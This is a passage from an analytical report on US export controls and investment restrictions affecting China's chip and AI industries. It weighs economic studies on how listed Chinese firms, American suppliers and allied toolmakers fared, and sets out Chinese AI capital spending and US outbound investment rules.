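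The results for the importers are more reliable, especially for patenting. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar one, the increases in patenting remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The products BIS kept under the rule were those with the greatest military value and the fewest foreign sellers. China's 15-year science plan, adopted in 2006, promoted domestic technology, and if it favoured those products, some of the extra research would have happened without the rule.

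Even so, the study supports the argument that restrictions backfire. Chinese suppliers worked harder on the goods that the United States withheld, and the importers lost few sales in the meantime. Similarly, Liu and colleagues cite research that found more innovation abroad in industries that depend on rare earths after China cut its export quotas for those metals in 2010. But the data on the 2007 rule end in 2013 and count patents rather than the performance of finished goods, so they can't show whether the Chinese suppliers caught up with American ones.

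### What happens to a company on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted products, the Entity List restricts named buyers, and the results for those companies have been much worse. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared companies on the list with similar companies not on it from 2012 to 2024. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

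| Measure | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employment | −33% |
| Profit | No significant effect |
| Solvency ratio (a company's own funds as a share of its assets) | No significant effect |

Companies on the BIS list shrank, but their finances didn't become significantly more fragile. They ran down their cash and kept most of their buildings and machines. They also cut staff by less than their revenue fell, as a company might if it expected the trouble to pass. The trouble mostly persisted, with revenue 35% lower in the first year and 82% lower after five years, though only companies listed before 2020 had been on the list that long.

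Albertson and colleagues suggest that a control on purchases reduces a company's sales so much because listed companies may have made worse products without American parts or been unable to fill their orders. Customers may also have left because a listed supplier looked risky. The data don't show which of these effects mattered most.

The finding on solvency is weaker than it looks. Of 1,227 Chinese names on the list, only 149 had usable accounts, and the study required at least three years of accounts after listing. This excluded any company that went bankrupt within a year of being listed, so the study shows only that the surviving companies were solvent, as one would expect.

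The average listed company in the sample had about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan, so the results are weak evidence about giants such as Huawei. SMIC, which has been on the list since 2020, reported record revenue in 2026. But BIS had listed SMIC on unusually mild terms, and Chinese customers had few other suppliers.

Supporters of restriction can cite the study as evidence that a listing is hard to evade and does serious damage. But it can't show that listings preserve the American lead in AI. If a listed maker of surveillance cameras loses half its sales to an unlisted Chinese rival, Chinese industry as a whole may have lost very little.

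### Does a listed company do more research or less?

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, is the most thorough study to find a decline. It matches companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies that had similar patent records. After listing, companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches, or 14.0% fewer when patents are weighted by how often later patents cited them.

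Companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States account for nearly all of the decline. Those without such partners filed more patents than before, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year. Companies with the most earlier patents also lost less. A listing therefore seems to hurt companies most when they depend on collaborators in the United States and have little research strength of their own.

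An early version of the paper suggested that listed companies made up for some of this by working with more inventors from Japan, South Korea and other rich Asian economies. That increase is gone from the revised version (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025), in which companies that had worked with Americans appear to have worked slightly less with other Asian inventors too.

The effects spread to companies that BIS had not listed. Unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields filed somewhat fewer patents, as did companies in fields that build on those technologies. But patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply ideas to the restricted ones. Liu and colleagues found a similar but stronger effect among suppliers after 2007. Han, Jiang and Mei, who measure decoupling by how much each country's patents cite the other's, also found that Chinese companies in the affected fields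 performed worse, according to Cao and colleagues.

Hayakawa and Yang studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending after companies were added to a US trade restriction list. Government subsidies to the restricted companies rose by about 23%. Their assets fell by about 6%, though the fall disappeared under a different method. The results cover only the year a company was added to the list and the next one, which may be too soon to see a change in research plans. A journal has since published the study as *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026).

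Other studies of companies on Chinese exchanges found increases in research. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, report higher research spending and more patent applications after companies were added to the Entity List, mostly among companies that faced strong competition and high production costs. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity, or research spending relative to a company's size, rose 16.58% in the year after a company was added.

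Hayakawa and Yang point out that research intensity can rise without any extra research. Suppose a company has assets of 2,000 million yuan and spends 100 million, or 5%, on research. If its assets fall by 6% to 1,880 million and its research budget stays the same, the ratio becomes

100 ÷ 1,880 ≈ 5.3%,

which is an increase of about 6%. That is too small to explain a rise of 16.58%. But if assets fell by 36%, as Albertson and colleagues found, the ratio would rise by more than half, even if the company hadn't hired a single additional engineer.

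### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in which restriction they examine, which companies they count as restricted and how they measure innovation.

| Study | Restriction | Companies counted as restricted | Research | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Rule on 59 products, 2007 | Earlier importers of those products | Up | Up |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Listed companies and their affiliates | Not measured | Down |
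| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–2022 | Stock-market companies in listed groups | No significant change | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List, data for 2017–2022 | Listed companies on the stock market | Up | Up |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, data for 2012–2024 | Listed companies with enough accounts | Not measured | Not measured |

#### One buyer or every buyer

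A control on a product affects all its Chinese buyers, or at least all those with possible military ties, so none gains much advantage over the others. A Chinese company that makes a substitute can sell to them all. This helps explain why the importers in the 2007 study lost only 3.4% of their sales and why their suppliers had reason to invest.

A listing affects one buyer, whose competitors can still get American parts. The listed company loses customers to them and has less money for research just when it needs new suppliers. A single listed company may also buy too little for a potential Chinese supplier to justify developing a new part. Huawei is an exception because its orders alone can support a supplier.

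Part of the 58% fall in revenue may be business that moved from the listed companies to rivals in the comparison group. If so, the method counts that business twice, as a loss for the listed company and a gain for its rival, and the true loss would be smaller than 58%, though still large.

#### What a patent measures

Economists count patents to measure innovation because the records are public, dated and go back decades. But a count gives a minor change to a bracket the same weight as a new way to etch silicon. Companies in China have also had reasons to file other than protecting inventions, because local governments subsidized patents and officials used them to judge which companies to support.

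These incentives may have grown stronger for companies that BIS lists. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), a study of manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023, found that those on the BIS list filed about 28% more patent applications. But the share of their applications that the patent office granted within 18 months fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The average share across all companies was around 9%.

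With those figures, a company that filed 100 applications a year before being listed would have won quick approval for nine of them. After the listing, it would file 128 and win quick approval for about seven.

Quick approval is a rough guide to quality, because the patent office gives priority to fields that the government favours and may take longer to examine an unfamiliar invention. But the share of applications that the office eventually granted also fell, by about 8 percentage points. The fall in quick approvals was concentrated in state-owned companies and in fields outside the government's industrial plans, where companies may have been filing to please officials. Liu and colleagues found more granted patents as well as more applications after 2007, so padding is less likely to explain their result.

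Patents filed abroad have the opposite problem, because a company could file fewer of them while inventing as much as ever. A patent protects an invention only in the country that grants it, and Cao and colleagues note that a listed company may lose foreign sales and with them its reason to file abroad. But lost sales can also reduce invention. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that the shrinking American market gave Chinese companies that focused on it less incentive to innovate, so they filed fewer patents in all overseas markets. A count of foreign patents can't separate the two explanations. Cao and colleagues judge quality from patents filed in the United States, Europe or the international system, so the 14.0% decline they found may partly reflect a loss of interest in filing abroad. The 9.9% decline they found is less open to this objection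 because that measure also counts patents filed in China.

#### Goods and colleagues

The two kinds of restriction also have different effects. A company that can't import an instrument can still have its engineers try to build a replacement, but a company that loses its research partners loses some of the people who would have known how to build one.

The 2007 rule mainly stopped shipments, while a listing also restricts technology and makes Americans wary of any contact. This would explain why Cao and colleagues found a decline among companies with American co-inventors and an increase among those without them. The second group responded much as the importers did after 2007.

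#### Which companies BIS lists

Hayakawa and Yang found that BIS was more likely to list companies with high productivity and large government subsidies. Such companies might have increased their research faster than others anyway, which would make a listing appear to stimulate innovation. Matching reduces this bias by comparing each listed company with an unlisted one that looked similar before the listing.

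But economists can match companies only on what the data contain. BIS may list a company because of classified information about its military contracts, and those contracts may bring in research money that the unlisted company it is matched with doesn't get. The subsidies that follow a listing are part of its effect on the company, but they may come at the expense of other companies. Albertson and colleagues cite research on Russia in which state support for sanctioned companies made credit scarcer for the rest. If that happened in China, listed companies look healthier than they should, because the unlisted companies they are compared with were getting weaker.

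The subsidies went mainly to the companies under the strictest licensing terms. Companies whose applications BIS reviewed case by case built up inventories instead. Subsidies and inventories could both keep research going for a year or two without making a company less dependent on American technology.

#### New companies that the data miss

Before the 50% rule, and again during its suspension, a listed company could move business to an affiliate that BIS had not named. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't systematically observe such affiliates. If a listed company moved half its business to a new affiliate, its own revenue would fall by 50% even though the group had lost no revenue.

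Some transfers are genuine sales. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020, and Honor could then buy American chips again. Huawei permanently lost Honor's revenue, but China kept a phone maker with much the same products and staff. The sale would therefore appear as damage from the restrictions in a study of Huawei alone, but would barely affect the results of a study of the whole Chinese phone industry.

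Hayakawa and Yang count the whole group as restricted, which creates the opposite bias. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* does the same. For example, it counts 14 publicly traded subsidiaries of the aircraft maker AVIC as restricted because BIS listed their parent. Some of these subsidiaries may have kept buying American goods. Including them makes the average effect of a listing look smaller than it was for the companies that lost their suppliers.

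#### The goods of 2007 and the chips of today

The 2007 study is the best evidence for the claim that lost imports spur domestic suppliers, but its 59 products were electrical equipment, machinery and other goods, most far simpler to make than an advanced AI chip. Foreign competitors could still sell many of those products to China, whereas the chip controls also restrict many foreign-made goods. Chinese buyers now have fewer alternatives, so domestic suppliers gain customers, but the controls also deprive those suppliers of tools they need.

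CSIS reports gains among Chinese toolmakers, mostly in equipment for older chips. These gains resemble the response of suppliers after 2007. A maker of cleaning or etching machines can improve its product in a few years if factories will test it. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography took ASML and its partners decades to develop, and four times as many patents wouldn't reduce that to a few years. The 2007 results make it likely that Chinese suppliers will try harder, but not that they will succeed at the steps where China is furthest behind.

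None of these studies measures the effect of the October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Those controls apply to all of China, so there is no unaffected Chinese AI developer to use as a comparison. Economists could compare developers that relied heavily on Nvidia with those that relied on it less. That would show whether the first group fell behind the second, but not how much the controls held back both.

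## What the restrictions cost American and allied suppliers

Each sale that a control prevents costs an American or allied supplier money. Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so most of the price of each extra chip is profit. If a chip costs 40 cents to make for every dollar of its price, losing $1 billion of Chinese sales takes away $600 million that could have gone to research, salaries or shareholders. Critics of the controls fear that suppliers will then do less research while foreign rivals win their customers and spend the revenue on research, weakening the industry whose lead Washington wants to protect.

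How much the restrictions hurt a supplier depends on whether it can sell the same goods to someone else. A company that can't make enough chips for all its customers loses little when it can no longer sell to some of them.

### Fewer American chips, more foreign machines

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, looks for lost sales in monthly trade records from January 2017 to August 2024. It covers 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from the United States, the European Union and five Asian exporters. It examines four rounds of US controls on products between 2020 and 2023, but not listings of individual companies.

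The triple-difference method adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose European exports of a restricted type of machine rise by 80% to China and by 10% to everyone else. Some of that 70-point gap may come from growing Chinese demand for chip-industry goods in general. If exports of unrestricted products also grew 10 points faster to China than elsewhere, the method subtracts those 10 points and attributes the remaining 60 to the controls.

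American chip exports to China fell by 21.6%, though this estimate is just short of statistical significance. American equipment exports didn't change significantly. But equipment exports from the other six economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year compared with the average before the controls. The increase was 139% for the European Union, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. Taiwan's exports to China fell by 38% for equipment and 26% for chips.

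The 66.2% estimate falls to about 37% in a stricter test that accounts for changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, though it remains statistically significant. The increase took about eight months to build up, as one would expect if factories needed time to order and install machines from new suppliers.

The results suggest that US controls on chipmaking equipment do little to reduce China's total supply if allies don't match them. China's imports of this equipment nearly doubled in the year to December 2023, and a smaller share came from the United States than before.

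Trade records, however, show where a machine was shipped from, not which company sold it. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, builds machines in Singapore, so some of Singapore's gain was American revenue. China's share of the company's sales rose from 28% in its 2022 financial year to 37% in 2024. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a ban on them reduces Taiwan's exports more than America's. Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's fall to its close ties with the American chip industry. The foreign direct product rule covers much of what TSMC makes, so part of that fall is an intended effect of the controls.

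The records also don't separate machines for advanced chips from machines for car chips, which Washington mostly did not restrict. Chinese factories bought machines early because they expected further bans. If a factory bought a machine in 2023 that it would otherwise have bought in 2026, some of the rise in foreign sales will reverse later.

### American suppliers of listed companies

Listing a Chinese company has a clearer cost for its American suppliers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a database of business relationships to study 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists. Over the 20 trading days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% relative to what market movements would have predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average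 supplier and about $130 billion in total.

The suppliers' accounts also got worse over the next three years, compared with those of similar American exporters to China.

| Measure | Change at affected American suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employment | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The suppliers also ended relationships with other Chinese customers, including companies that BIS had not listed. They may have feared that those customers would resell the goods to a listed company, which could make the supplier liable. The suppliers didn't find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. The listed companies took on new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more, especially those in allied countries.

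These findings support the critics' claims that suppliers lose customers and their rivals gain. But the sample covers all industries and the companies' accounts end in 2022, so the findings provide little evidence about the effects of the country-wide chip controls. The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, so it can't be compared with a year's lost sales.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) found that over the 11 trading days around an announcement, American suppliers' shares fell by 2.7% relative to the market's usual pattern, and Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.5%. Investors evidently expected business to move from the American suppliers to the Chinese ones. The American figure is close to the New York Fed's, but the two studies are only partly independent because they use the same database and many of the same listings.

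The gains to Chinese suppliers are less certain than their share prices suggest. Their return on assets rose by only about 0.4 percentage points. The draft is labeled "very preliminary" and is inconsistent about whether these suppliers became more innovative. Its summary reports more patent filings, but its detailed results describe a decline.

Export controls can also reduce sales that they don't prohibit. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia, found that affected companies exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. China is a much larger market than Russia, but American chipmakers may find it easier to sell elsewhere, so the size of the Russian effect isn't a good guide to the effect of controls on China.

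Supporters of the controls accept that they reduce American companies' sales. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the New York Fed study, argues that American companies' performance relative to their rivals is what matters. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign competitors sell China what Americans can't, helping Chinese companies develop substitutes and later export them. This is an argument for controls that also bind foreign suppliers, but such controls don't help an American company that has lost a customer to a Chinese supplier, because allied rules can't restrain Chinese suppliers.

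### Whether lost sales reduce research

The Liu, Ruan and Zheng draft gives some support to the claim that American research suffers. The suppliers kept spending the same share of revenue on research, but their revenue fell, so their research budgets presumably fell too. Their new patents were also worth less, judging by stock market reactions, and later patents cited them less often.

But companies across the same industries show similar declines in patents, and the share of revenue they spent on research fell by about 1.5 percentage points even though their revenue didn't fall significantly. Losing Chinese customers is therefore a poor explanation for their cuts. Something else may have been affecting those industries, including the suppliers.

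CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of harm. It examined the 30 companies that were in a leading index of chip shares in September 2024 and used their calls with investors to assess which ones the controls had affected. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each measure.

| Measure | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, other companies |
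|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

The evidence does not establish that the 2022 controls increased research spending, because demand for the AI data-centre chips they targeted soared soon afterwards. CSIS acknowledges that the affected companies were mostly those best placed to profit from the boom. They might have spent even more on research with full access to China. The choice of companies also favours a positive result, because a company that the controls had badly damaged might have dropped out of the index before 2024. After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. CSIS had no patent figures for the 2022 controls because patent offices publish applications only after about 18 months.

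The most alarming estimate comes from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, which models what would happen if American chip companies lost the whole Chinese market. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them:

$151.3 billion × 0.507 ≈ $77 billion.

The industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on research, so the model assumes that research would fall by the same share of the lost sales:

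$77 billion × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion.

That is about a quarter of what the industry spent on research in 2024. The model also gives results for smaller losses.

| Assumed loss of American chip sales to China | Lost sales in the first year | Less research |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the "Entity List" case | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion |
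| 100%, full decoupling | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion |

Full decoupling has not happened. ITIF calls its scenario hypothetical and notes that the United States has imposed only a limited set of controls. The 10% case is also an assumption, not a measurement of what listings have cost.

The model treats every lost Chinese sale as a permanent loss. That is more realistic for a maker of ordinary chips than for Nvidia during the AI boom, when American data centres would buy the chips that China couldn't. The model also assumes that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, so rivals from South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan can take over most of the sales. Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales in the first year. In practice, the rule would keep some of those rivals out of China, so Chinese companies could gain more than the model predicts.

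The CSIS figures show that American chip companies could lose some Chinese business and still increase research spending while demand elsewhere was booming. They don't show what would happen in a slump, when Chinese orders would be harder to replace and research budgets tied to revenue would shrink, as ITIF assumes.

### Dutch and Japanese equipment rules

Washington had asked its allies to restrict machines because of the gap in the trade figures. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and cover 23 types of equipment, including some for cleaning, depositing and etching layers. The Dutch rules followed in September and required licences for ASML's most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. China was plainly the main concern, though neither government named it in its rules.

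Chinese factories had months to buy before the rules took effect, and ASML kept shipping many of the newly restricted machines under licence until the end of the year. It could also keep selling older models. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. Delays at other customers had freed some of those machines for China, so the controls weren't the only cause of the increase.

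In October 2023 BIS claimed control over two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained very little American technology. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models in September 2024. The restrictions stayed much the same, but ASML now applied to its own government for licenses, which mattered to the Dutch government.

An ally that restricts its own toolmakers bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to the United States and other countries. It also risks losing sales to a neighbour. For example, if Japan restricted exports of an etching machine to China and South Korea didn't, a Korean company might win the order. CNAS (2026) calls this a coordination problem, because no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

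### The Korean plants in China

South Korea has a different problem because its two largest chipmakers own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants produce a large part of both companies' output and need American tools and spare parts, so the October 2022 controls threatened them even though South Korea is a US ally.

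BIS first gave the companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", which let them import approved equipment indefinitely without separate licences. In August 2025 it announced that this status would end on 31 December. BIS said it would license equipment to keep the plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It then approved a year's worth of equipment for 2026.

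Annual approval is much better for the companies than a ban, but it makes planning difficult because a memory maker decides on new production lines years before they earn money and can't predict every part that will break. Each renewal also gives Washington a chance to ask Seoul or the companies for something in return.

Letting the plants age might not serve the American aim either. If they can't upgrade, they will gradually lose customers, probably to Chinese makers such as CXMT and Yangtze Memory. But letting them upgrade would put more advanced machines and trained workers in China, where Beijing could one day use both. Limiting the plants to maintenance postpones the choice between these risks.

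### A law to make allies match

The MATCH Act would ban sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies for restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion with the MATCH*. Instead of trying to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules, the US would give them 150 days to do so. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend American controls to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), which endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 22 April 2026.

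The bill also covers servicing. Because Chinese factories already rely on many foreign machines, this would have a more immediate effect than a ban on new sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that a company such as ASML or Tokyo Electron that serviced those machines in violation of the rules could in theory face fines, seizure of assets or loss of access to American technology. It also says that the House and Senate versions are the same in substance, though the Senate's puts more emphasis on incentives for allies.

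If their foreign competitors faced the same controls, American toolmakers would no longer have the disadvantage that Bonnet and colleagues measured. But they wouldn't regain their Chinese sales, and their competitors would lose sales too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets and warns that its breadth and treatment of allies raise serious questions for Europe.

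The threat works best against companies that can't do without American parts. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so it would find it hard to refuse. Makers of simpler tools could respond by replacing American components, in which case American suppliers would lose sales and Washington would have less control over the next generation of machines. A published 150-day deadline would also give Chinese factories another chance to buy early, as they did in 2023.

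## How investment has shifted

Stocking up on machines before a deadline is expensive, and Chinese chipmakers and AI companies get the money from four main sources: platform companies, which spend their profits or borrow; venture investors and state funds, which both buy stakes in private companies; and stock market investors, who buy new shares. Adding up the four would count some money twice. For example, a state fund's stake in a start-up can also appear in the venture capital figures, and the $10 billion Alibaba raised by selling shares in August 2026 to pay for data centres can count as both stock market funding and capital spending.

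| Flow | What the money buys | Recent figure for China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance | Servers, data centres, land | Very roughly $140 billion in 2026 |
| Venture capital | Stakes in private companies in all industries | $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| National chip funds | Stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers | 344 billion yuan for the latest fund, over many years |
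| Share sales by high-tech companies | New shares in listed companies | Nearly $60 billion from January to September 2026 |

### Capital spending

Tencent's capital spending grew sixfold in a year. The figures below are in billions of yuan. Alibaba's come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and Tencent's come from Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* and Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

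| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| January–March 2026 | – | 31.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.8 | 52.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 |

Alibaba's last two quarters work out at about $36 billion a year. Tencent expects its spending to stay near the current peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), so its total for 2026 should be about $37 billion. ByteDance was considering up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 spending, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026). Together that makes

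$36 billion + $37 billion + $70 billion = $143 billion,

or about a fifth of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 after their first-quarter results. By late October the American plans came to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

The Chinese companies' lower revenue accounts for about $525 billion of the $580 billion gap. The four American companies had sales of about $1.6 trillion in 2025 and planned to spend about 45% of that amount in 2026. The three Chinese companies had sales of about $450 billion. If they also spent 45%, their total would be about $200 billion. Other factors, including chips that the Chinese companies wanted and couldn't buy, account for the remaining gap of less than $60 billion.

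This split is rough, because a chip shortage also reduces revenue by limiting how much computing capacity cloud companies can rent out. But Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business brings in less than a quarter of its sales, so even if that business were much larger, Alibaba would still be far smaller than Amazon.

The chip controls have a larger effect on what the money buys, because computing power from Chinese chips costs two to four times as much. If a dollar buys a third as much in China, $143 billion of Chinese spending is equivalent to $48 billion elsewhere, and the US lead grows from fivefold to fifteenfold. This estimate overstates the difference, because some of the money goes to buildings and imported chips, but the spending totals alone clearly understate it.

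Tencent's accounts also show that the main constraint on investment can change. In the third quarter of 2025 it made a profit of about 63 billion yuan but put only 13 billion into capital spending, and it said at the time that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business. A year later its revenue had risen by 8% and its capital spending by more than 500%, so revenue can't have been what limited its spending in 2025.

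Cash was tighter by late 2026. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion, though The Standard reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan. Tencent counts them in its operating cash flow, so its capital spending figure may leave out much of what it pays for compute. Some of Alibaba's extra spending covered higher prices for chip components and did not add capacity.

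ByteDance can still borrow easily. It asked banks for $20 billion and obtained $29.6 billion, at an opening margin of only 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Its profit for the first half of the year fell by less than a tenth, to $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The American companies don't have much spare cash either. They invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and earned $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), from a Turkish investor site.

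The November rule on rented computing has made chips the constraint on investment again. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its investment plans and its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. He expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% next year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. Tencent said its next model would take longer to train, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Tencent doesn't expect the import limits to hurt its cloud revenue, because the services that drive it can run on Chinese chips. Wu said Alibaba would train its models mainly on its own chips in 2027 and 2028, HK01 reported. Given the chip constraint, a fall in Alibaba's spending next year would be weak evidence that its managers had lost faith in AI.

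### The US rules on investment

The US Treasury Department restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum technology, adding to the export controls that limit what Americans may sell to Chinese companies. President Biden ordered the investment restrictions in August 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. Depending on what the Chinese company does, an investment may be prohibited, allowed but reported to the Treasury, or unrestricted.

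In AI, US investors may not invest in a developer whose system is for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must report an investment if the system was trained with more than 10²³. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which falls in the reporting range.

The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says the concern includes the "intangible benefits" that come with American money. A venture investor may sit on a start-up's board, recruit its managers and introduce it to customers. Someone who buys a few shares on the Hong Kong exchange does none of this, which helps explain why the rules exempt publicly traded securities. But the exemption is generous if the concern is the money itself, because a company can hire the same engineers with the proceeds of a share sale as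 with venture capital.

Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025, when it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the defence act for 2026. A later president can no longer end it just by withdrawing Biden's order. The Treasury proposed new rules under the act in October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December, and the law requires a final version by 13 March 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The old rules apply until the new ones take effect.

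| What the Chinese company does | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a model with 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations | Report, or ban for some uses | Ban |
| Sells an application built on another company's model | Usually neither | Ban |
| Makes high-bandwidth memory | Ban, under the rules on advanced memory and packaging | Ban, by name |
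| Designs ordinary chips | Report | Report |

The proposal would ban investment in the developer of any AI system, which the Treasury now calls "super intelligence". According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), that includes a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model. Investment in a Chinese start-up that used Alibaba's Qwen to book restaurant tables would therefore be banned. The Treasury dropped computing thresholds because it thinks no single measure can now identify advanced models. The simpler test is easier to enforce, but it doesn't separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.

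Publicly traded shares and some investment funds would stay exempt. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists new exceptions for bank lending and for underwriting, in which banks sell a company's new shares. Investors who break the rules could be fined twice the value of the deal and ordered to sell their stake.

In the first 21 months of the current programme, the Treasury received only about 100 notifications. That could mean that the rules deterred investors, that few still wanted to invest, or that some failed to report, and there is no record of the deals that the rules prevented.

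### Why foreign venture capital left

Foreign investors left China's start-ups mostly before these rules took effect. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Biden signed his order in August 2023, so it can't explain a fall in the five years before, though investors who saw it coming may have acted early. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced in June 2023 that its Chinese arm would become a separate company.

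Wang attributes the fall to growing tension between the two countries, which the order then made worse. But China's own policies and economy also gave investors reasons to leave. Venture investors make money when a start-up is sold or lists its shares. Beijing's regulatory campaign of 2020–2022 made listings riskier, and lockdowns and the property slump reduced what start-ups could expect to earn.

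Wang's percentages also need to be read carefully. If an American fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the measure counts the full $100 million. And the foreign share falls when Chinese state funds invest more, even if foreigners invest as much as before.

Money.bg's *Китай ще блокира американския капитал за своите AI пионери* reports that American investors provided over 20% of Chinese start-up funding before 2018 and less than 2% by early 2025, but gives no source. If the figures are about right, little American venture money was left to stop when the ban came, and its main effect is to keep that money from returning.

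Venture investment in China still came to $27.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $98.4 billion in the United States, according to KPMG figures in UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). Moonshot alone raised $3.5 billion, or 13% of the Chinese total. A well-known AI developer can evidently raise large sums without American venture funds. Losing investors who were used to early risks probably matters more to a start-up with no products yet.

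### Beijing's limits on American money

China now also restricts these investments. In late 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, a maker of AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had moved its registration to Singapore, but its founders were Chinese. Beijing opened an investigation into possible illegal foreign investment and technology exports. Money.bg reports that officials questioned two founders and barred them from leaving the country.

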